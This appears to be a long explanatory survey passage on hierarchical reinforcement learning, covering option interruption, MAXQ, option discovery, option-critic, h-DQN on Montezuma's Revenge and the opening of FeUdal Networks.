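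Sutton and colleagues describe interruption as an improvement that takes almost no extra work, because the agent reuses values it has already computed. But Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, points out that an agent needs values in every state to interrupt its options, whereas one that always finishes them needs values only in the states where it starts them or where they can end. Learning the additional values generally takes more exploration, computation and memory. Interruption therefore adds little work for an agent that has planned over all states, but not necessarily for one that has to learn from experience.

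### Hierarchies of machines and MAXQ

Two other designs from the same period also rely on a programmer's knowledge, but leave more for the agent to learn. In Parr and Russell, *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, the programmer writes a partial program. At each point, the program takes an action, calls another program, returns to its caller or leaves a choice to the agent. The agent learns only what to do at these choice points, which also form an SMDP. In a maze with about 3,600 states, Parr and Russell's program let the agent choose a direction at each intersection and a strategy for getting round obstacles. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9 million iterations to perform as well as their agent did after 270,000. When they planned with a known model instead, converting the problem took 866 seconds and solving it took 185, compared with 4,544 seconds without the program. They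 acknowledge that the speed-up reflects the knowledge in the program.

In MAXQ, Dietterich's design, the programmer specifies when each subtask is finished and how good each way of finishing it is, and the agent learns how to carry it out. MAXQ therefore has more in common with the feudal system than with options that come with finished policies. It splits the value of the whole task into a sum of values for the subtasks, so the agent can ignore parts of the state that are irrelevant to a given subtask. For example, a robot's route usually doesn't depend on what it is carrying. MAXQ learned substantially faster than flat Q-learning when it used such simplifications, but without them it did about as well as Parr and Russell's method, or worse.

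The two designs also aim for different kinds of optimality. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it is the best overall policy that the hierarchy can express. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains the difference with a room that has two exits. Suppose the near exit is 3 steps from the agent and 20 from the destination, while the far exit is 6 steps from the agent and 10 from the destination. If the subtask is just "leave the room", a recursively optimal agent takes the near exit and needs 23 steps, while a hierarchically optimal agent takes the far exit and needs 16.

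Parr and Russell's method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, and so does Q-learning over a fixed set of options. MAXQ converges only to a recursively optimal policy, but its subtasks are easier to reuse, since a policy for leaving the room by the nearest exit doesn't depend on where the agent is going next. The programmer can avoid the detour by making the destination part of the subtask's input, but the agent then has a larger subtask to learn. Reward hiding in the feudal system involves a similar tradeoff.

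### Two costs of commitment

The agent in the interruption theorem learns values on the assumption that it will finish every option, but then interrupts some of them. The theorem leaves open whether the agent would have learned to make other choices if its learning had accounted for interruptions. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) shows that it might, and that this can matter more than the interruption itself. The paper separates an *execution loss*, which comes from sticking to unfinished subtasks when acting, from a *policy loss*, which comes from having learned what to choose on the assumption that every subtask will be finished.

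The example is a small grid with a large obstacle in the middle. The agent starts in the bottom row, near the right-hand corner, and has to reach the top left corner, with a penalty of 1 for each step. It can go left along the bottom and up the left corridor, or up the right corridor and left along the top. The higher level picks a target cell five steps away, and the lower level takes the shortest path to it. Two corners have shortcuts that work by chance. Entering the bottom left corner gives the agent a 50% chance of ending that step two cells further up the left corridor, and entering the bottom right corner gives it a 50% chance of landing in the top right corner.

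Liu and Jing combine two higher-level policies with two ways of acting:

| What the higher level has learned | Finishes every subtask | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| The best choices for an agent that finishes every subtask (go left) | −12 | −11 |
| The best choices for an agent that chooses again at every step (go right) | −14 | −8 |

An agent that finishes every subtask can't benefit from either shortcut. On the left, its first target is one cell above the corner. If the shortcut carries the agent past that cell, it walks back down, so the route takes 12 steps whether or not the shortcut works. On the right, its first target is halfway up the corridor. If the shortcut carries the agent to the top, it walks back down four cells, so the route takes 14 steps either way. The left route is therefore better for this agent, with a return of −12.

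If that agent keeps its preference for the left route but chooses again at every step, it no longer walks back. It needs 10 steps when the shortcut works and 12 when it doesn't, an average of 11, so the execution loss is 1.

An agent that has learned to choose again at every step goes right and reaches the bottom right corner in one step. If the shortcut fails, it takes one step up and one step back to try again. The shortcut fails once on average, which adds two steps, and after a success the agent has five more steps to go. The total is 8 steps, so the policy loss is 3, the difference between −11 and −8. The worst of the four combinations is an agent that has learned to go right but then finishes every subtask. It gets −14 because it relies on a shortcut that it can't use.

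Liu and Jing proved that the same order holds in every two-level hierarchy, although some of the returns may be equal. Choosing again at every step is the best way to act if the higher level's policy is optimal for the way of acting it was trained with and everything below it stays fixed. Without that optimality, the result can fail. For example, a policy might pick "go to the left end" in even-numbered cells of a corridor and "go to the right end" in odd-numbered ones. An agent that finishes its subtasks reaches an end, but one that chooses again at every step can go back and forth forever. The interruption theorem doesn't require an optimal policy, because its agent switches only when switching has a higher value.

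Hierarchies with more than two levels must meet a further condition, which is that the top level can choose anything a lower level can. Otherwise, choosing again from the top can make things worse, because the levels in between maximize their own rewards. Liu and Jing give a counterexample.

They also measured both losses with option-critic, an algorithm that learns its own options, in a version of the four rooms where a third of feasible moves went to a random neighbouring cell. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal.

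| Agent | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes every option | 48.8 | 28.9 |
| Same agent, but chooses again at every step | 41.8 | 23.4 |
| Higher level retrained for choosing again, with options frozen | 34.0 | 18.0 |
| Both levels learned for choosing again from the start | 16.5 | 16.8 |

The results with four options varied widely between agents, with a standard deviation of about 35 steps in the second row, so the differences there are less certain than they look. The last row doesn't isolate the policy loss, because those agents also learned different options.

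The benefit of choosing again depends heavily on randomness in the task, as the grid example suggests. Liu and Jing tested this on a simulated walking robot with HAC, a hierarchical agent that sets itself subgoals. Without retraining, choosing again at every step raised the success rate from 49% to 72% in a version of the task with random disturbances, but only from 92% to 94% in the standard version. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, a different option-learning agent with two options gained about 0.5%, far less than the variation between runs.

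An agent may still do better to finish its options while it is learning. The agents in the last row of the table did so when collecting experience, and only their value estimates were calculated as if they would choose again at every step. Agents that actually chose again at every step from the beginning of training did worse. Liu and Jing attribute this to poorer exploration and to the lower level's training data, because when an agent keeps abandoning an option, the data rarely show where that option's behaviour leads.

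## Can an agent learn its own options?

Sutton, Precup and Singh could see that hallways mattered in a four-room building, so they gave their agents options for walking to the hallways. An agent without such help can derive options from the layout of the environment, since some places are worth reaching whatever the task, or from the task's own reward.

### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A *bottleneck* is a state that the agent must pass through to get from one well-connected region to another. For example, suppose cells A, B and C form the left room and D, E and F form the right one. The agent can step between any two cells in the same room, but it can only change rooms through a doorway between C and D.

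Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways of finding such places. McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for states that are common in successful attempts at a task and rare in failed ones. If the agent starts in A and has to reach E, every successful attempt passes through D, but an attempt that never leaves the left room doesn't. Q-Cut (Menache and colleagues, 2002) treats the states as a network and finds the weakest set of links that separates the start from the goal. Here that is the single link between C and D, since any other cut would take at least two links. Şimşek and Barto (2008) measured how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. The shortest path runs through C for six of the ten pairs of other cells, while no shortest path between other cells runs through A.

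The agent then trains an option with a reward for reaching the bottleneck. McGovern and Barto's method needs some successes first, so it can't help an agent find a rare reward for the first time. The network methods need an explicit map of states and transitions, which is impractical when the states are images or continuous positions. Klissarov and colleagues add that researchers generally have a poor understanding of how aiming for bottlenecks contributes to reward or to faster planning.

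### Options from the graph Laplacian

*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) starts from the same kind of network but, instead of looking for particular states, uses the *graph Laplacian*, a matrix that records which states are neighbours. Multiplying the simplest form of this matrix by a list of numbers, one per state, gives for each state the sum of the differences between its number and its neighbours' numbers. An *eigenvector* is a list that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the *eigenvalue*. When the eigenvalue is small, the numbers change little from one state to the next.

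In the two rooms, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same number everywhere. The next eigenvalue is about 0.44, with this eigenvector:

| Cell | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −1 | −1 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |

For cell A, the difference from B is 0 and the difference from C is −0.44. The total is −0.44, which is 0.44 times A's own value.

The signs separate the two rooms, although the matrix contains no information about rooms. Machado and colleagues turn the eigenvector $e$ into an intrinsic reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

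$$r(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

An agent that walks from A to E through C and D collects rewards of 0.44, 1.12 and 0.44. The option stops where the agent can't collect any more positive reward, in E or F. Reversing all the signs gives a second option, which leads to the left room. Machado and colleagues call these behaviours *eigenoptions*. They tend to be easy to learn because the reward changes on most steps, not just at the end.

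The eigenoption in the example goes through the doorway and on to the far side of the next room. The same happened in the four rooms, where the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway. Machado and colleagues argue that this helps exploration. They calculated the average number of steps an agent choosing at random needs to get from one state to another. Adding options that lead to doorways increased that number in the four rooms, because an agent with such options keeps moving between doorways and rarely takes enough single steps in a row to reach a corner. Hallway options had helped Sutton and colleagues' agents find their goals sooner, but Machado and colleagues averaged over every pair of states, including the corners.

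The first few eigenoptions also slowed exploration, because one long option can undo dozens of single steps. But with enough eigenoptions, including some that cover shorter distances, the agent explored much faster than with primitive actions alone.

### Option-critic

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes an agent that learns its options without subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options, and any option can start in any state. The agent adjusts the options' policies, their termination functions and the higher-level policy that chooses among them at the same time, all to increase the return from the task.

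The method relies on three linked values. The value of option $o$ in state $s$ is an average over the actions that the option's policy $\pi_o$ might take:

$$Q(s,o) = \sum_a \pi_o(a \mid s)\, Q_U(s,o,a)$$

Here $Q_U(s,o,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ while following option $o$. It is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of arriving in the next state:

$$Q_U(s,o,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, U(o,S_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right]$$

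$U(o,s')$ is the *value upon arrival* in state $s'$, the same mixture of continuing and stopping as in intra-option learning:

$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

$V(s')$ is the expected return if the higher level chooses afresh. Bacon and colleagues use a version of intra-option learning to learn the values.

To improve the options' policies, the agent follows the gradient of the expected return $J$ with respect to their parameters $\theta$:

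$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} w(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a)$$

The weight $w(s,o)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ while following option $o$, with later visits counting for less. The formula is an ordinary policy gradient, except that the state includes the current option. Following the gradient makes actions with a high $Q_U$ more likely. Because $Q_U$ includes reward earned after the option stops, an option that opens a door gets credit for a reward the agent finds behind it while following the next option. Reward hiding in the feudal system prevents this kind of credit.

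The gradient for the termination function is easier to understand if the value upon arrival is rearranged:

$$U(o,s') = Q(s',o) - \beta_o(s')\,A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

$A$ is the *advantage* of continuing the option over choosing afresh. Suppose continuing is worth 5 and choosing afresh is worth 6, so the advantage is −1. If the option stops with probability 0.2, the value upon arrival is 5.2. Raising the probability to 0.3 raises the value to 5.3. If continuing were worth more than choosing afresh, stopping more often would lower the value instead. The gradient with respect to the termination parameters $\vartheta$ adds up these effects over all states and options:

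$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} \propto -\sum_{s',o} w'(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s',o)$$

Here $w'(s',o)$ measures how often the agent arrives in $s'$ with option $o$ running. Because of the minus sign, a negative advantage raises the stopping probability, so an option learns to stop in states where the agent would do better to choose again. The 1999 interruption rule makes the same change in a single step, whereas option-critic makes it gradually as it trains the options.

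### The original experiments

Bacon and colleagues first tested option-critic in the four rooms. The goal was in the east doorway, and each move had a one-in-three chance of failing and taking the agent to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with four or eight options learned the first task about as quickly as two flat agents and recovered faster after the goal moved. The options were more likely to stop near doorways, although the algorithm doesn't treat doorways differently from other cells.

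"The Option-Critic Architecture" also reports results on four Atari games, using an agent with eight options trained for as many episodes as the original DQN. The agent scored higher than DQN on Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon, but not on Ms. Pac-Man. In a separate run on Seaquest with two options, one specialized in moving up and the other in moving down. The Atari results showed that an agent could learn options from pixels without subgoals, but DQN was a flat agent from 2013, and stronger flat agents already existed.

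### Why learned options collapse

Bacon and colleagues noticed that the options became shorter during training, which they attribute to the objective. A flat policy can already earn the highest possible return, so several long options can equal it but never beat it. The agent therefore loses nothing through *option collapse*, in which either one option learns the whole task and the others go unused, or every option stops after one step and the higher level has to make a new decision each time.

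The termination gradient favours options that last only one step. If $V$ is the value of the best available option, that option has an advantage of 0 and every other option has a negative advantage. The update can then only raise the stopping probability, as Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *When Do Options Help?*. While the value estimates are still changing, an option's value may drop below the best option's in one state after another, and each time the option becomes more likely to stop there. It doesn't become less likely to stop when it is the best option again. In the Atari experiments in *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017), the stopping probability quickly rose to 100% when the agent had no incentive to continue an option.

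### Charging for each switch

For their Atari agents, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient so that an option would continue if it was nearly as good as the best one. Harb and colleagues later justified this by assuming that choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes little. They therefore subtract a *deliberation cost* $\eta$ from the return each time an option stops, and the agent maximizes the result.

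This replaces $A$ in the termination gradient with $A + \eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.02, an option that is 0.01 worse than choosing afresh becomes more likely to continue. Longer options also spread the penalty over more steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is about $0.11\eta$ per step for an option that continues with probability 0.9 at each step, compared with $\eta$ for an option that always stops after one step.

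Harb and colleagues added the cost to a new version of option-critic based on A3C, a flat agent that learns from several copies of a game at once. They tried two versions of the cost, one that covers only the next possible switch and one that also includes later switches. The table shows some of the final scores.

| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 740 | 6,012 | 401 | 19,950 |
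| A3C | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |
| Option-critic, no cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Cost of 0.02, next switch only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Cost of 0.02, later switches too | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |

With a penalty of 0.02 on the next switch, option-critic improved in all four games. The published A3C scores are higher in three of them, but those runs began from different starting positions, so the scores may not be comparable. The results were also erratic. When the agent counted later switches too, it scored 0 on Hero with a penalty of 0.005 and 13,835 with 0.01. The right penalty depends on the size of a game's rewards, so someone has to tune it.

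The options did become longer. In Amidar, a game about covering a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the agent ended up choosing a new option at every step when there was no cost. With a cost, it kept the same option for long stretches and stopped at certain intersections.

The assumption about computation fits a robot that plans by simulating the outcome of each option. It fits Harb and colleagues' own agent less well, because a single network computes the options' values and policies from the same features. In that agent, the deliberation cost mainly favors long options. It prevents options from shrinking to a single step, but it does nothing to keep them different from one another. An agent that used one perfect option for the whole task would earn the highest return and never incur the cost of switching.

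### Other remedies

Some later methods change how options terminate. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Harutyunyan and colleagues (2018), who separated the termination rule the agent acts on from the one it learns about. The agent can then follow long options and use the experience to learn shorter ones. Another approach trains the termination function to make an option's outcome predictable, on the assumption that predictable options are useful.

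Other methods reward options for being different from one another. In DIAYN, a 2019 method, the agent picks one of several skills at random, and a second network predicts which skill it is from the states the agent visits. The intrinsic reward rises with the probability the network assigns to the correct skill. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ per step when that probability is 1, and 0 when it is 1/8, which is chance level. But skills can be easy to tell apart without being useful, and Klissarov and colleagues note that skills learned this way tend to cover only a small area. These methods usually run each skill for a fixed number of steps, so they don't learn when to stop.

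### Does learned termination help?

Bacon and colleagues' agents learned their own termination functions, and later researchers found that adding options improved performance. It would be natural to credit longer behaviours. Liu and Jing tested this in the four rooms by forcing every option to stop after one step. In a version where each step costs 1, they measured the average number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000:

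| Termination | 1 option | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 962.5 | 821.4 | 377.2 | 117.4 |
| Forced after every step | 963.2 | 822.3 | 384.4 | 122.5 |

The gain from more options was almost the same when each option was limited to one step. In the original version, where only the goal gives a reward, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight.

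Liu and Jing also proved that a termination rule designed only to maximize return brings little benefit. If it uses the same values as the higher level, it stops every option at every step. If the higher level explores and the termination rule doesn't account for this, the rule can keep a familiar option running when the higher level would have tried an uncertain alternative. In the worst case, the agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate, whereas an agent that always stops after one step loses less and less over time. However, Liu and Jing also give an example in which blocking exploration helps.

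They trace the benefit of extra options to a fault in how each option learns. The original settings make the options' policies almost deterministic. From an even choice among four actions, an estimated advantage of 0.032 raises an action's probability above 99.9%. The option then hardly ever tries anything else, even if the action was a poor one. In one version of the task, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. But the extra options served as backups, and the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

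A simpler fix worked about as well. In the version that rewards only the goal, Liu and Jing made the agent take a random action 10% of the time during the second half of training. With this change, a single option needed 55 steps on average instead of 307, about the same as the 56 needed by eight options without the random actions.

This casts some doubt on the 2016 moved-goal test. The flat actor-critic agent in that test used the same nearly deterministic policy as the options, so its slower recovery may be due partly to the same fault rather than to the lack of a hierarchy. Liu and Jing kept the goal in one place, so they didn't repeat the test.

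### Learning options without the task reward

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, returned to the Laplacian. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns options from game images while it plays. One neural network approximates the eigenvectors by learning numbers that change slowly over time. Some things that change slowly, such as a countdown timer, are outside the agent's control, so the network must also predict which action the agent took between two images. This directs it towards things the agent can influence. A second network learns two options for each eigenvector, one that increases its value and one that decreases it. A third network chooses among primitive actions and options to maximize the game's reward. As the options take the agent to new places, the first network gets better data for deriving the next options.

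Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games known for difficult exploration or credit assignment. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, its median score was 0.69 and its mean 0.54. It did better overall than Rainbow and IQN, two flat successors of DQN, and about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plays several copies of the game in parallel. After 6% of the training in Private Eye, Wayfarer had learned an option for reaching a gun, a key item in the game. Getting there with primitive actions takes about 600 correct decisions. No agent scored above zero in Pitfall!, although Wayfarer had learned options for crossing some of its obstacles.

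Lintunen and Machado also trained a version without options, which is a better test of what the options contribute. Halfway through the usual training, the full agent's median score was 2.5 times that of the version without options, and its mean score was 1.2 times as high. This gap suggests the benefit varied a lot from game to game, though each game had only three runs. Another version used options only to explore and never learned their values. It was competitive in the hardest games to explore but did worse overall.

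Wayfarer's design avoids both kinds of collapse. Each option has its own intrinsic reward, so the options don't all learn the same task, and each stops with a fixed probability at every step, so training can't shorten it. The higher level can still stop using the options. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent relied heavily on options just after it discovered a room, then shifted to primitive actions as the room became familiar. This is consistent with the original explanation of collapse, because options add little once the agent has a good flat policy.

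Agents can learn lasting options from pixels, at least in Atari games, if each option has its own goal and a designer decides how long the options last. Learning both the goals and the durations from the task reward alone remains unsolved. Liu and Jing regard the deliberation cost and the predictability objective as stopgaps because both keep the stopping probability low without removing what makes it rise. Liu and Jing leave open whether either can be proved to help.

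## How did h-DQN combine hand-defined subgoals with deep learning?

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) introduced h-DQN (hierarchical DQN), in which people define the subgoals and deep networks learn to choose among them and reach them. Option-critic, from the same year, instead learned its options from the task reward. In h-DQN, the higher level, or *meta-controller*, picks a goal from a list. The lower level, or *controller*, then picks primitive actions until the agent reaches the goal or the episode ends. An *internal critic* checks whether the agent has reached the goal and gives the controller an intrinsic reward of 1 if it has and 0 otherwise.

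In the options framework, each h-DQN goal defines an option that can start anywhere and stops when the agent reaches the goal. The design also follows the feudal rule of reward hiding. If the meta-controller picks a locked door before the agent has a key, the controller still receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door. h-DQN doesn't follow the rule of information hiding, because both levels receive the whole state.

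### Two Q-functions on two time scales

Each level is a separate DQN. The controller learns $Q_1(s,a;g)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. Its target is

$$y_1 = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_1(s',a';g)$$

where $r$ is the intrinsic reward. The meta-controller learns $Q_2(s,g)$, the value of choosing goal $g$ in state $s$:

$$y_2 = F + \gamma \max_{g'} Q_2(s',g')$$

Here $F$ is the total extrinsic reward the agent collects while pursuing $g$, and $s'$ is the state in which the controller stops. Training reduces the squared difference between each network's output and a target computed with an earlier version of the same network.

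Suppose the agent is by a ladder and the meta-controller picks a key as the goal. The controller reaches the key after 60 steps, and the game awards 100 points. The controller's replay buffer gains 60 entries, the last with an intrinsic reward of 1 and the others with 0. The meta-controller's buffer gains one entry, which records that choosing the key as the goal when the agent was by the ladder led to 100 points and to a state where the agent has the key.

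| | Meta-controller | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | a goal | a primitive action |
| Learns from | extrinsic reward | intrinsic reward |
| Stores an experience | when a goal ends | after every step |
| Buffer size in the Atari experiment | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

The discount factor in $y_2$ applies once per goal, however long the goal took. The 1999 version of Q-learning for options would use $\gamma^k$ for an option that lasted $k$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward on the 200th step keeps about 14% of its weight for a flat agent, but a reward earned during the fourth goal keeps 97% for the meta-controller, so distant rewards still count at the start of the task. However, the meta-controller does not favor a goal that takes 50 steps over one that takes 100 if both bring the same reward and end in the same place.

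Both levels explore ε-greedily. The meta-controller starts by choosing goals entirely at random and gradually does so less often. The controller has a separate exploration rate for each goal. With a single rate, the random moves that help the agent find the key would also make it fall off ladders it had already learned to climb. Kulkarni and colleagues set a goal's rate to 0.1 if the agent reaches that goal more than 90% of the time and to 1 otherwise. They also lower all the rates to 0.1 over time, which matters for hard goals because an agent acting at random would almost never reach one 90% of the time.

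### One network for every goal

The controller is a single network that receives the goal as part of its input. In the Atari experiment, the input is the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, and a fifth image that is blank except for a mark at the goal's location.

h-DQN uses the same network weights to pursue every goal, so what the agent learns on the way to one goal affects how it pursues the others. With a network for each goal, each would have to learn separately what a ladder looks like, how far a jump carries and which objects are deadly. A new goal needs only a new mark on the fifth image, so the design could handle many goals. Kulkarni and colleagues describe both as potential advantages, but did not compare h-DQN with a version that has separate networks.

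Two later groups preferred a separate network for each subgoal in Montezuma's Revenge, the game that Kulkarni and colleagues used. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, found that a shared network got worse at subgoals it had already learned as it moved on to the next, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Andersen, Vrancx and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations*, found separate networks "vastly superior". Sharing a network offers little benefit with only a handful of goals, so these results don't rule out a benefit with hundreds.

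h-DQN also shares less than it could. It stores each step only with the goal the agent was pursuing at the time, so an agent that passes a ladder on its way to the key learns nothing directly about the goal "reach the ladder". Intra-option learning would use the step for both. Andersen and colleagues added a limited form of this by copying the steps that led to an unintended subgoal into that subgoal's buffer.

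### A chain of six states

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the idea with tables of Q-values instead of neural networks. The environment is a row of six states, $s_1$ to $s_6$, and the agent starts in $s_2$. Choosing left always moves the agent left, while choosing right moves it right half the time and left otherwise. The episode ends in $s_1$, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited $s_6$ and 0.01 if it hasn't. The reward therefore depends on the agent's history, not only on its current state and action.

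Every state was a possible goal. The hierarchical agent earned an average reward of about 0.13 per episode over ten runs, while Q-learning settled on going straight to $s_1$ for 0.01. The hierarchical agent learned to choose $s_4$, $s_5$ or $s_6$ as its goal.

An agent that always tries to go right reaches $s_6$ before $s_1$ in one episode out of five, so the best possible average is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.208$. The hierarchical agent's average of 0.13 means that it reached $s_6$ in about 12% of episodes. Some of the shortfall comes from exploration, since the agent still took at least one action in ten at random. Even an agent that otherwise always went right would average only about 0.17 with that much randomness.

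The Q-learner struggled with credit assignment. Every reward arrives on the step from $s_2$ to $s_1$, and the Q-learner has only one value for that step, which averages a few rewards of 1 with many of 0.01. The values of states further right are discounted copies of that average, so they are always lower than the value of finishing at once. Kulkarni and colleagues present the task as a demonstration of goal-driven exploration, but exploration can't be the whole explanation. An agent that moves at random reaches $s_6$ about once in 121 episodes, so the Q-learner must have received the reward of 1 many times early in training.

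The meta-controller can avoid this problem. If it picks $s_1$ as the goal when the agent is in $s_6$, it stores the whole walk back as one experience that starts in $s_6$ and earns 1. The value of 1 then reaches $s_6$ without passing through $s_2$. A flat agent could do something similar if its state recorded whether it had visited $s_6$. The experiment therefore shows a benefit of learning over longer stretches of behaviour, but against a baseline whose state lacked this crucial information.

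### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down to the floor, get past a moving skull and fetch a key, which is worth 100 points. The player then goes back up and opens one of two doors for another 300. According to Le and colleagues, the whole sequence takes more than 200 primitive actions, even when played perfectly. DQN scored 0 on the game, and Gorila, a version of DQN that trains on many machines at once, averaged 4.16. A3C did score, but needed hundreds of millions of frames.

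Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom object detector to supply candidate goals and reported results for six: the top-left door, the top-right door, the middle ladder, the bottom-left ladder, the bottom-right ladder and the key. They define a goal as a relation between two objects. In this game, the first object is always the player's character and the relation is always "reaches", so the meta-controller only has to choose the second object. The same format could express other goals, such as a bullet reaching an asteroid in Asteroids.

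Training had two phases. For about 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller picked goals at random while the controller learned to reach them. Both levels then learned together for another 2 million steps. The first phase reduces non-stationarity because choosing a goal already has a fairly predictable result when the meta-controller starts to learn.

During the second phase, the average score rose gradually to around 400, the most the agent can earn for the key and one door, while DQN's stayed at zero. The agent first learned to reach easy goals, such as the middle ladder and the right-hand door, and later the key and the bottom ladders. The meta-controller initially chose all six goals about equally often, but by the end it favoured the key and the two bottom ladders. In one sample of play, it first chose the key, and the agent ran into the skull and died. The meta-controller then chose the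 bottom-right ladder, the key and the top-right door, and the agent reached all three.

The score curve covers only the second phase, so it leaves out more than half of the agent's training. The result is also for one room. Lintunen and Machado count 24 rooms in the game's first level, and a player has to visit at least 15 of them to finish it. Kulkarni and colleagues say that to play the whole game, the agent would also need to discover objects automatically, have a short-term memory and be able to interrupt an option.

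### Attempts to repeat the result

*SDRL* (2018) reports that, over ten runs in the same room, h-DQN did not reliably reach 400 points within about 2.5 million samples. This may not contradict the original result, which took about 4.3 million steps including the first phase.

Le and colleagues gave the agent one life per game. With several lives, an agent that has the key can let itself be killed and reappear at the start, much closer to the doors. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) adds that the skull disappears after one collision, so even a second life makes the room much easier. With only one life, h-DQN never mastered getting the key, even when Le and colleagues cut its subgoals to two, the bottom of the right-hand ladder and the key.

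They blame the higher level because, when it picks a bad subgoal, the lower level fills its buffer with experience from situations that don't matter for the task. In their own system, a person specifies the correct order of the subgoals, and the lower level still learns by deep Q-learning. Within 4 million frames, this system learned to reach both the ladder and the key in 89 of 100 runs, but almost half the runs failed to learn the door subgoal.

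In a second test, Le and colleagues used 16-room mazes where the agent had to make 10 to 12 choices among four or five subgoals. h-DQN earned no reward until they gave it the first half of the route, and then its success rate levelled off at 30%. Even with subgoals, a sequence of ten or more choices can be too long for ε-greedy exploration to find.

*Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (Roderick, Grimm and Tellex, 2017) identifies another weakness of h-DQN, which simplifies the meta-controller's choices but not its view of the game. The meta-controller therefore has to learn the value of six goals from raw images. Their method instead gives the higher level a short, hand-defined description, such as which room the agent is in and how many keys it has. Dayan and Hinton's managers also had a simplified view, which risks hiding details that matter.

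### What people supplied

The agent learned from pixels how to reach each object, and from the score which objects to go for and in what order. People supplied the list of objects, the detector that finds them and the test for whether the agent had reached one. The middle ladder, the two bottom ladders, the key and the top-right door are stops on one route through the room, and the top-left door is another exit that the key opens. This information helped the agent a lot, because a flat agent has to discover that any of these places is worth visiting.

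h-DQN is also easy to follow because a person defined and named its goals, as with the maze commands of 1992. A log of the goals might read "bottom-right ladder, key, top-right door", and anyone who has seen the game can tell what the agent is trying to do and where its plan went wrong. The names describe only what the critic checks, not how the controller gets past the skull.

The name "bottom-left ladder" is also ambiguous, since the agent passes that ladder both on the way to the key and on the way back. *SDRL* defines each subtask by where it starts and ends, for example "from the key to the lower left ladder, with the key". This tells a reader more, and the paper suggests that it also makes subtasks easier to learn. Its agent reached 400 points after about 1.5 million samples, but people had to specify more of the task in advance, including rules for how the subtasks fit together.

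Later researchers automated parts of this work. Andersen and colleagues derived the subgoals from ten human demonstrations, at points where the pattern of movement changed. Their agent reached human-level scores in the first room within 2 million steps, but still used a hand-designed program to find the character and the key on the screen. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) started with locations found by edge detection, then found more subgoals by grouping the agent's experiences and looking for unusual ones.

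Researchers still use hand-defined goals for this game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first room with five statements, four about where the agent is and one about the key, and reuses h-DQN's controller network. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the task into eight milestones, each with a Python function that checks the positions of objects on the screen. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used no hand-defined goals, but two of the subgoals its agent learned were close to the ladder and key that Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen by hand.

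## How do FeUdal Networks learn their own subgoals?

h-DQN can pursue only the goals that people list for it. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind rebuilt the feudal design of 1992 from neural networks, so that the agent could learn its own subgoals. They call the system FuN, its higher level the *manager* and its lower level the *worker*. The manager's commands are vectors. FuN has to learn what the vectors refer to, which ones to issue and how to carry them out.

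### From the screen to an action

At each time step, FuN computes an action from a screen image as follows:

1. A convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, turns the image $x_t$ into a list of features $z_t$, which both levels use.
2. Another layer turns the features into the manager's *latent state* $s_t$, a list of numbers that serves as its learned summary of the situation.
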